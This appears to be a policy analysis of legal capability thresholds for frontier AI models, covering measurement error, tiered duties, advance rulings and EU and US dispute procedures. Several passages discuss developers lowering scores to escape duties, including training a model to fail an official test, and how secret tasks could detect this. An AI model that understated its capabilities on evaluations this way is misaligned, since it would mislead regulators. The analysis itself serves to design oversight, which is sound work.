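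Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the general law on administrative procedure, so a challenger has to rely mainly on that kind of argument or on the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

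Anthropic has since proposed a way to make such decisions more predictable. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for scoring a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. With this scale, the two sides in June would have had a common question to argue about. To work as a legal trigger, the scale would also need a threshold, an agreed scoring method, and approval from somebody other than the developers.

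### When the scheme is voluntary

Developers can decline the classified cyber review under Executive Order 14409, and the order disclaims any intention to create enforceable rights. In principle, these terms resolve most of the legal objections. Vagueness doctrine protects people from punishment under unclear laws, and due process applies when the government takes away something the law protects. A developer that loses nothing when officials designate its model therefore has little basis to sue, even if the threshold is secret. A claim based on damage to reputation would also be weak, because "covered frontier model", unlike "supply chain risk", is hardly a derogatory label.

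The disclaimer prevents a developer from suing to enforce the order's own terms, such as the 30-day limit on government access, but it cannot remove constitutional rights. The consequences for a developer that declines are therefore important. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned the House committee that his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if its developer bypassed the order's procedure.

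Courts can find coercion in a scheme that is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission said it only advised booksellers about objectionable books, but police visited shops after its notices arrived. The Supreme Court treated the advice as censorship. That was a free-speech case, and a court might be less suspicious of pressure on a company to submit software for a security test. One official's remark is also weaker evidence of coercion than a series of police visits. But if Commerce began to demand licences from developers that skipped the review, designation would carry a legal burden, and the secrecy of the threshold would become a serious weakness.

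The government could meet most of the objections without revealing its hacking tasks. It could publish the kinds of ability that count and the rule for doubtful scores, and give each developer its own result, unclassified reasons and time to reply. It could also disclose the threshold to employees with security clearance, which would give their companies actual notice, but a start-up with no cleared staff would still have to guess the threshold.

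## All-or-nothing duties and duties that rise by degrees

Few developers would go to court over a doubtful score unless a lot depended on it. If a duty applies in full at 70%, a developer that scores 69% avoids the whole cost of complying. A law can make that one point matter less by increasing the duty gradually as scores rise.

### The expected cost of an error

The expected cost of a testing error is the chance that the test puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold, multiplied by the size of the duty that begins there. Suppose full compliance costs $20 million a year and the test has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. One law imposes the whole duty at a score of 70%, while another imposes it in four steps of $5 million, at 61%, 67%, 73% and 79%. The table gives the expected amount of duty a developer would wrongly bear or escape.

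| Model's true score | One step of $20 million | Four steps of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | $0.1 million | $1.3 million |
| 69% | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
| 70% | $10.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 73% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

For example, a model at 69% has a 25% chance of a reading of 70% or more, and 25% of $20 million is $5 million. The four steps protect this developer well, but a developer at 73% does worse under them because its model is now exactly on a boundary.

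The steps make mistakes smaller but more frequent, and leave the average error per model unchanged. If true scores are spread evenly between 40% and 90%, the single threshold misplaces about one model in 42, with an error of $20 million each time. The four thresholds misplace about four times as many, with an error of $5 million each time. Both average roughly $480,000 per model.

Smaller mistakes are still easier for a company to survive and less likely to end in litigation. Smaller steps also reduce the incentive to score just under a threshold. Suppose a developer could lower its model's score by two points at a cost of $8 million in sales. That would be worth doing to avoid a duty that costs $20 million, but not one that costs $5 million.

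### Firms that stay below a threshold

French labour law provides the best-known evidence that companies respond to all-or-nothing duties. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. In its model, some firms that would otherwise have grown stop at 49 because a little more growth would not cover the cost of the added duties. The paper estimates that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for larger firms, and that they cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

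Those estimates depend on firms really having stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcounts on firms' tax returns with payroll records, where a false entry brings heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll records. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at an actual headcount of 50, and these firms kept growing about as fast as others.

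Compliance also followed the declared workforce. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the real workforce did. *How much do legal size-contingent thresholds impact the size distribution* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) had found only a small effect on firm sizes. It estimated that smoothing France's thresholds would reduce the share of firms with fewer than ten employees by 0.4 percentage points. The threshold clearly changed what firms reported, but its effect on how many people they employed is much less clear.

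A developer's own test score is more like the headcount on a tax return than the payroll record, because the company that produces it has an interest in the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates of risk, and a score threshold creates the same incentive. Economists could see the French spike because they had data on thousands of firms. Nobody could yet detect a similar cluster in AI, because there are only a few dozen frontier models and hardly any binding duties depend on a score.

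### Training a model to a lower score

A developer can also reduce the ability itself. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

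The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the agent chooses (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced this skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in later training. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

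*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability any further. The company did not say that it wanted to escape a legal duty, but if a law had imposed one at 85% on this test, the cuts would have exempted the model.

That would partly achieve what the law intended. The released model fails on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, so it is less reliable for an attacker. But it is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, and its developer would have no duties under a single threshold at 85%. If lesser duties had started at 40% and 60%, the cuts would have removed only the duties that start at 85%.

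A lower score reflects the safety that legislators want if the model has become less capable at all tasks of that kind, including tasks the developer has never seen and tasks run in scaffolds built by other people. The developer is avoiding the duty if it has trained the model to fail the official test, or has removed only the material that the test covers. An authority could check for this with secret tasks. If a model's score fell by ten points on published tasks and by two on secret ones of equal difficulty, most of the fall would be specific to the published tasks.

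Open models need a further check, because other people can retrain them. If a few days of training on hacking material restored the 90.5%, the cut would mostly hinder people who lack the skill to retrain a model. Under the European Commission's computation criterion, whoever restored the ability would rarely count as the provider of a new model.

Outsiders can check only part of Moonshot's account. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July and could test its successor using the published weights, but the version without the cuts and the test itself both belong to Moonshot. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find faults in their own software, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may well be less useful for that.

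### Tiers and sliding scales

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for model providers, and California's law has two for developers, but neither law sets a series of test-score thresholds. Developers' own frameworks come closer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most describe levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards.

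British nuclear regulation has a middle tier between acceptable and unacceptable risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The middle tier covers a hundredfold range, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten cannot move a plant straight from "broadly acceptable" to "unacceptable".

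Tiers give a developer near a threshold more certainty about the worst that can happen, because an error changes its duties by one tier at most. But the authority has to define several sets of duties and justify every boundary. The tiers also have to be wide compared with the error. In the invented example, the four thresholds are six points apart. If each has a margin of twice the standard uncertainty on either side, the margins of neighbouring thresholds meet, and no score between 58% and 82% is safely inside a tier.

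Some duties could instead rise smoothly, such as the amount of outside testing or insurance a developer must buy. If the cost rose by $1 million for every point between 60% and 80%, the average error of 1.2 points would change the bill by $1.2 million. No developer would face a sudden jump, but every developer in that range would have an uncertain bill and a reason to argue over each point. A scale like this also adds the same amount for every point, although going from 79% to 80% may add much more danger than going from 60% to 61%.

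### Early-warning levels

A warning level is a lower threshold that triggers only further testing. In the 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag models that might be approaching a critical level. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones. Reaching one leads to mitigation as well as assessment, in proportion to the risk, so these levels create a lower tier of duties rather than serving only as warning levels.

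Suppose the full duty begins at 70% and the warning level is 65%. A model whose true score is 70% would score below the warning level in about one of every 2,300 single runs. A false alarm might require the developer to do another 25 runs, costing about $27,000 at the prices assumed for the coding test, which is far less than a $20 million duty.

This is probably the cheapest way to improve certainty, because money is spent on extra measurement only where it is needed. Legislators would have to add one more number and a deadline for the extra tests. Those tests should vary the scaffold, since a poor one can lower a score by far more than five points. If scores rise by six points a month, as on FrontierMath, a developer's next model could skip the whole warning zone. The developer and the authority also still need a decision rule for when the further tests give a result like 70.1%.

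### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

A law could bring a model into a category when it scores 70% or more and release it only when its score falls below 67%. If a model's true score is exactly 70%, a retest would then have about a 2% chance of releasing it, compared with 50% under a single threshold of 70%. A lower exit threshold would be useful when a test changes version, and under the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, which shifts as those models improve.

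The drawback is that a model's duties depend on its past scores. Two models that both score 68% have different duties if only one of them once scored 70%. A developer that makes a covered model safer, lowering its score from 71% to 68%, also keeps the same duties until the score falls further.

French law uses waiting periods to keep temporary changes in a firm's size from triggering duties. From 2001 until a reform in 2019, a firm's duties began only after it had exceeded the workforce threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years. For some duties, including profit-sharing, the reform requires five consecutive years above the threshold. Such delays suit a workforce that changes with demand, but a frontier model could be obsolete before the waiting period ended. For AI, several tests within a few weeks would serve the same purpose.

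### Grace periods

A firm that met the French condition had another year to comply. A grace period lets a developer repeat the test, challenge the result or prepare the safeguards before it has to pay for them. The increase in duties is just as large when the period ends, and the law needs rules on when the period starts and whether a new version of a model restarts it.

The public bears the risk during a grace period. The rules could reduce that risk by requiring temporary measures at once. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. A grace period after release would be almost useless for open models, because nobody can recall them.

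### The case for one clear threshold

Every added tier gives companies and authorities another boundary to dispute. If lawyers and experts cost $1 million per dispute whatever is at stake, resolving four $5 million disputes costs four times as much as resolving one $20 million dispute. Detailed commitments can also be hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework with capability levels and matching safeguards, and it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on risk reports and a safety roadmap, and puts its notes on safety levels in an appendix. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

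A single threshold is also easier for employees, customers and officials to check, though people can still mistake where it lies. French firms that declared exactly 50 employees had fewer works councils than those that declared 51, and Askenazy and colleagues suspect that some managers thought the duty began at 51. They blame the wider avoidance partly on complicated definitions of workforce, which differed between tax and labour law, and partly on weak monitoring. They propose that officials check firms' sizes against reliable data. By the same reasoning, an AI law with one threshold and an independent test might be avoided less than one with four thresholds and self-reported scores.

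Some duties work only when done in full. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a developer gains little by protecting three-quarters of its servers. Developers can still grade security by the attackers it has to stop. Google DeepMind's new standard for misuse risks, Security Level 2+, starts from a lower level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups. But each level has to be complete before it works, and moving up a level is a large and mostly fixed expense. A single threshold with a warning level below it therefore suits weight security better than a series of small steps. Small steps suit duties that a developer can do more or less of, such as outside testing and audits.

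## Getting an answer in advance and contesting a decision

Even with tiers and warning levels, a developer near a boundary is still unsure of its duties. It will want an answer before it spends money on a model, and a review if it thinks an authority has decided wrongly. The provider in the earlier example, which plans a training run of about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, could need both. Suppose it wants to sell the model in the EU and the United States, and expects the model to score close to the leading models and to be good at hacking.

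### Answers that other regulators give in advance

In an advance ruling, an authority tells a firm, before the firm acts, how a rule applies to it. The firm can rely on some of these rulings much more than others.

| Procedure | Legal force | Time taken | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax: private letter ruling | Binds the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) towards the taxpayer who asked | Often about six months | Wrong or missing facts, or a deal that differs from the one described |
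| US securities: no-action letter | Binds nobody; staff say they would not recommend enforcement | No fixed time | Different facts, or a change of view |
| US medical devices: 513(g) request | Binds nobody; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its view of a device's class | 60 days by law | A different device or intended use |
| US medical devices: De Novo request | A formal classification decision | 120 days by law, often longer | Reclassification on new evidence |
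| EU customs: binding tariff information | Binds customs offices across the EU, and the trader | Normally 120 days | Wrong or missing facts, a change in the tariff, or the end of three years |

A no-action letter does not stop the securities commissioners from taking action or investors from suing. An IRS letter ruling is much safer to rely on. If the taxpayer was honest and did what it described, the IRS will not normally withdraw the ruling for past years, even if it later decides the ruling was wrong.

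However, the IRS ordinarily declines to rule on mainly factual questions, and whether an untrained model will reach 70% on a test is such a question. Although an authority could not sensibly promise that an unbuilt model will lack an ability, it could commit to the test version, scaffold, number of runs and decision rule it will apply. The developer would then know, for instance, that a finished model averaging below 67% under that protocol would trigger no duties for the next year. EU customs offices do something similar when they classify goods by composition. Their rulings cover only goods that match the description, and the trader has to show that a shipment does.

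The AI Act has no equivalent. Article 52 lets a provider argue against classification only if its model meets the legal condition, so the developer in the example has nothing to contest and no right to an answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) encourage informal contact with the AI Office during training. That may be useful, but EU courts protect a company's expectations only when an authorised source has given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, and an informal email would probably not meet that standard.

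### A determination from the NSA

In the United States, section 3(b)(i) of Executive Order 14409 lets a developer get an early answer on hacking ability by asking whether an unfinished model is a covered frontier model. In principle, the developer could have that answer months before release and adjust its plans.

The order's text in the Federal Register leaves out most of what makes a ruling dependable. It sets no deadline for the answer, since the 30-day limit applies only to the government's access to covered models. It does not require the government to give reasons. It also does not specify how long an answer lasts, which matters because a model below the threshold halfway through training may cross it by the end. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it to hold the government to a favourable answer. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps.

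A negative answer from the NSA would not necessarily stop other departments from acting either. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without citing a test score. The NSA's determination is therefore closer to a no-action letter than to a tax ruling. Many no-action letters are public, so other firms can learn from them, but the determination leaves no public record.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless advises developers to start testing their models' cyber capabilities, arrange security clearances and allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. It adds that a company that does not participate may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. For a developer with a model that is strong at hacking, asking for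 an answer in advance is probably worthwhile despite the weak guarantee.

### Signing the EU's Code of Practice

In Europe, a developer can prepare for classification by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Its safety chapter describes one way to meet the duties for systemic-risk models, and a developer may sign it before any of its models is in that class. If one of its models later crosses the threshold, the developer will already have done much of the work needed to comply.

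Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a provider, and has no effect on whether a model belongs in the class. According to the guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to explain how they comply by different means, and can expect more requests for information and access. *Article 101*, the provision on fines, also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting them.

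Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the provider still has to demonstrate it. The guidelines reserve a presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under that presumption, an authority has to accept that a provider complies with the duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes signing the Code as creating this presumption, contrary to the guidelines.

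The Code may also be too demanding for a company that only just crosses the threshold. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Among other remedies, they asked for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption that these models belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission has since adopted rules for evaluations and fines, but they do not cover such disputes.

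### Protection in return for certification

American proposals for safe harbours would give developers more protection than the Code does. A safe harbour is conduct that the law treats as compliance or shields from penalty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care to be certified, and in return would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse their models.

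The unit of regulation would be the company, as in the spending trigger that Ball proposed with Ramakrishnan. That would suit a developer near a threshold, since its protection would not depend on whether one model scored 69% or 71%. But the protection covers only claims by people harmed by the developer's customers, so it would not excuse a developer that had broken its own framework under SB 53.

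Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower exchange in the RISE Act of 2025. It would have shielded developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors used their models, provided the developers published specified information about those models.

The main objection is that a safe harbour can protect careless companies. Certifiers that compete for paying customers have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees. A developer could also be negligent in a way that its certifier never checked, and the safe harbour might then leave the victim with no one to sue except a criminal who has no money. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and has government oversee the certifiers. Yet Ball also doubts that traditional regulators can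 adapt quickly enough to AI, and officials who cannot keep up with the technology may struggle to recognise a lax certifier.

A safe harbour that covered only measurement error would largely avoid this objection. Suppose a developer registers its test plan in advance, follows the official protocol, keeps a record of every run and gets a score below the threshold. If an authority later measures a score above it, the developer would have to comply from then on but would owe no penalty for the earlier period. It would lose this protection if it had hidden runs or knowingly used a poor scaffold. Victims could still sue the developer for carelessness about anything other than its legal status.

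### Notice and objections under Article 52

If the chips run faster than planned and the developer's estimate rises to 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks no passage as changed by the Digital Omnibus.

| Step | Time limit | Who has to make the case |
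|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will | The provider |
| The provider argues against classification | With the notice | The provider |
| The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments | None | The provider must already have substantiated them |
| The Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert | None | The Commission, under the Annex XIII criteria |
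| The provider asks for reassessment of a designation | No sooner than six months after the decision | The provider, with new reasons |

The developer has to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can do this by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, along with facts such as the model's size and expected use of tools. The Commission will also consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold, and here the excess is only 4%.

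The provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption, and its arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. Measurement error makes this harder. If each score has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, the provider's model would have to trail a leading model by more than four points for the gap to be clear. Even then, the Commission might still consider a model five points behind to be among the most advanced.

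Under the guidelines, if the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it will give the provider a draft of the decision, access to the Commission's file and a chance to respond. The final decision must include reasons. Objecting does not suspend the duties, and a provider whose arguments are rejected will have owed them since the model first met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so a provider that was right from the start still has to comply while it waits. A provider that has signed the Code must also confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, possibly before it has received a reply.

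After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the provider learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### Designation and reassessment

When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties start only once the Commission has informed it. A provider that failed to make a required notification is worse off, because its duties date back to when the model met the condition and it may also be fined.

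A designated provider that asks for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A much stronger generation of rival models would be a good reason, since the Act compares models with the most advanced ones. It is more doubtful whether an error in the original test would qualify. Suppose reviewers discover in month seven that a fifth of the tasks were broken. The tasks were already broken when the Commission made its decision, so only the discovery is new. A sensible authority would accept the request, but Article 52(5) provides only that the Commission "may decide" to reassess, so it could refuse. The provision also mentions only models designated under Annex XIII, and gives no similar right to a provider whose objections to the computation presumption have failed.

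A provider must wait six months before it can ask for reassessment, and by then it may have replaced the model. Moonshot released the successor to Kimi K3 about three months after UK AISI and CAISI had tested the original.

As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no provider had contested a classification or requested a reassessment, and the Commission had designated no model. Notices and objections may be confidential, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has objected. The Commission has begun to use other powers. On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models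 in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### When the Commission tests the model itself

The Commission can also run its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which the Omnibus also left unmarked, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. It may do this to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model. Neither ground expressly covers testing an unclassified model to find out whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class, but the AI Office could argue that it was checking whether the provider had broken its duty to notify.

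*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the testers do.

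Switching off logging keeps secret test tasks from leaking into training data, but it also leaves the provider without its own record for checking a surprising score. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that logs are essential for security, and proposed controlled test environments instead. The final text keeps the power to have logging switched off but limits it to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

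CCIA Europe won some other changes. The final version gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, up from 14 in the draft, though the association had asked for four weeks. Providers can now also submit reasoned objections to an expert. But the Commission kept its power to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a preliminary case that the provider has broken the law and a risk of serious damage. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models, and a provider could make that argument in court.

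The interim-measures clause does not mention a hearing, but the Act's provision on procedural rights, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, applies the EU's general market surveillance safeguards to model providers. These safeguards normally require an authority to hear a company before acting and to give it at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority may act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

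A provider facing a fine can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file, except the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not specify whether the raw transcripts of a test count as internal, and it gives the provider no right to a retest.

### How closely EU judges look at a test

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, such as a designation or the rejection of its objections, and normally has two months and ten days to do so. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A provider that has only classified itself has no decision to challenge.

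When EU judges review the Commission's complex technical assessments, they look for manifest errors rather than redoing the assessments. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a merger of packaging companies, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion.

In 1991 the Court of Justice held invalid a Commission decision that relied on a comparison between machines. The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because, in its view, a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court found that the Commission had not heard the university, had given inadequate reasons and had relied on experts who lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. A provider could make the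 same complaints about a finding that its model equals "the most advanced" ones.

Judges have also found errors in a study. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. An expert committee had relied on an experiment with rats and calculated how full their lungs were using the density of single particles, although the particles form clumps that take up more space. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. The short text allowance that ruined DeepSeek-R1's score was a similar mistake, because it too was an unsuitable assumption that affected everything calculated from it.

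The courts give authorities more room when science is uncertain and the possible harm is serious. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not considered the ban justified. The institutions had explained why they disagreed and had some evidence of a danger to people. By the same reasoning, a designation based on a well-documented but uncertain biology test would probably be upheld, though it would be much more likely to be annulled if the Commission could not describe the test setup.

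Court review is slow. The titanium dioxide classification applied from October 2021, so companies had to follow it for nearly four years before the final judgment. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision being challenged. The General Court can suspend it temporarily only if the company shows that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and judges rarely regard lost money as irreparable. A judgment on an AI model would therefore mostly settle fines and guide later cases.

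### A quicker way to settle a disputed score

Food inspectors and anti-doping bodies settle measurement disputes in weeks, and legislators could borrow much of their procedure. Under EU food law, a business can have another expert review the documents behind a laboratory result. In Britain, inspectors commonly divide a food sample into three parts, one for the official laboratory, one for the business and one held in reserve. If the first two results conflict, the Government Chemist, a public official with an independent laboratory, analyses the third part as referee.

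For AI, the procedure could start by giving the developer its score, the exact settings and the transcripts. Only outside experts bound by a duty of confidence would see any secret tasks. Transcripts can reveal disagreements that are not visible in a score. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have helped but would not. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer. A laboratory that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score from identical transcripts, and the parties could resolve that difference without another test.

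In anti-doping, an athlete can demand analysis of a second sample, and the case is normally dropped if the second result does not confirm the first. For an AI model, a frozen copy can serve as the second sample, so the authority should keep one or require the developer to do so. The law also has to specify how to combine the results. The anti-doping rule works less well for noisy scores. The table assumes a threshold of 70% and single runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

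| Rule | Chance of wrongly covering a model at 69% | Chance of wrongly exempting a model at 71% |
|---|---|---|
| One run decides | 25% | 25% |
| Developer may demand a second run, which must also reach 70% | 6% | 44% |
| Developer may demand a second run, and the average decides | 12% | 31% |
| Always two runs, and the average decides | 17% | 17% |

If only the developer can demand a retest, the rule favours the developer, because nobody rechecks a score that was too low by luck. If the authority can also demand one when a score falls just below the threshold, averaging the scores treats both sides equally. More runs would reduce errors from chance variation between runs, but not those that come from the choice of tasks or from the laboratory. The referee should therefore use its own equipment and, if the law concerns general ability, a fresh set of tasks.

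Anti-doping rules also offer a sensible way to divide the burden of proof. The law could presume that an accredited laboratory followed the protocol. The developer could rebut this by showing a departure from the protocol that could reasonably have caused the result, such as a wrong token limit. The authority would then have to prove that the departure did not cause the result. A developer would not have to prove that its model lacks an ability, which is close to impossible, and could not defeat a result by pointing to a trivial error. To impose a fine, the authority should still have to prove the breach itself.

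### What happens while the parties argue

A timetable of about a month looks achievable. METR usually needs one to two weeks to test a model, which leaves time for a few days of reading transcripts, a week for written objections and a few days for the decision. The EU's minimum of 21 days for answering preliminary findings would take up most of that month, but it applies to fines, which can be decided later.

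Whether the developer may release its model during that month is harder to decide. EU food law does not let a request for a second opinion delay urgent action against a danger. In principle, waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > c × t

Here p is the chance that release during the dispute would cause harm that waiting would prevent, H is the size of that harm, c is the weekly cost of delay and t is the number of weeks. A four-week delay at $50 million a week costs $200 million. If the possible harm is $10 billion, waiting is worthwhile when p exceeds 2%. Nobody can estimate p that precisely for a model near a threshold. Besides the developer's losses, delay takes time from organisations that would have used a good hacking model to find and repair their own flaws.

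Whether a developer should release its model before the referee finishes depends more on how it releases the model than on a point or two on the test. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June, so it could reasonably begin with a limited group of customers, under temporary safeguards, while the referee works. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so it should wait for the result.

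Other duties can follow the same logic. Protecting the weights and reporting incidents should start at once, because a theft during the dispute would be permanent, but an expensive outside audit can wait a month. The law could end the temporary restrictions at a fixed deadline unless the authority gives written reasons for extending them, to keep it from winning by delay. The law could also make the losing side pay for the referee, to discourage developers from objecting merely to gain time.
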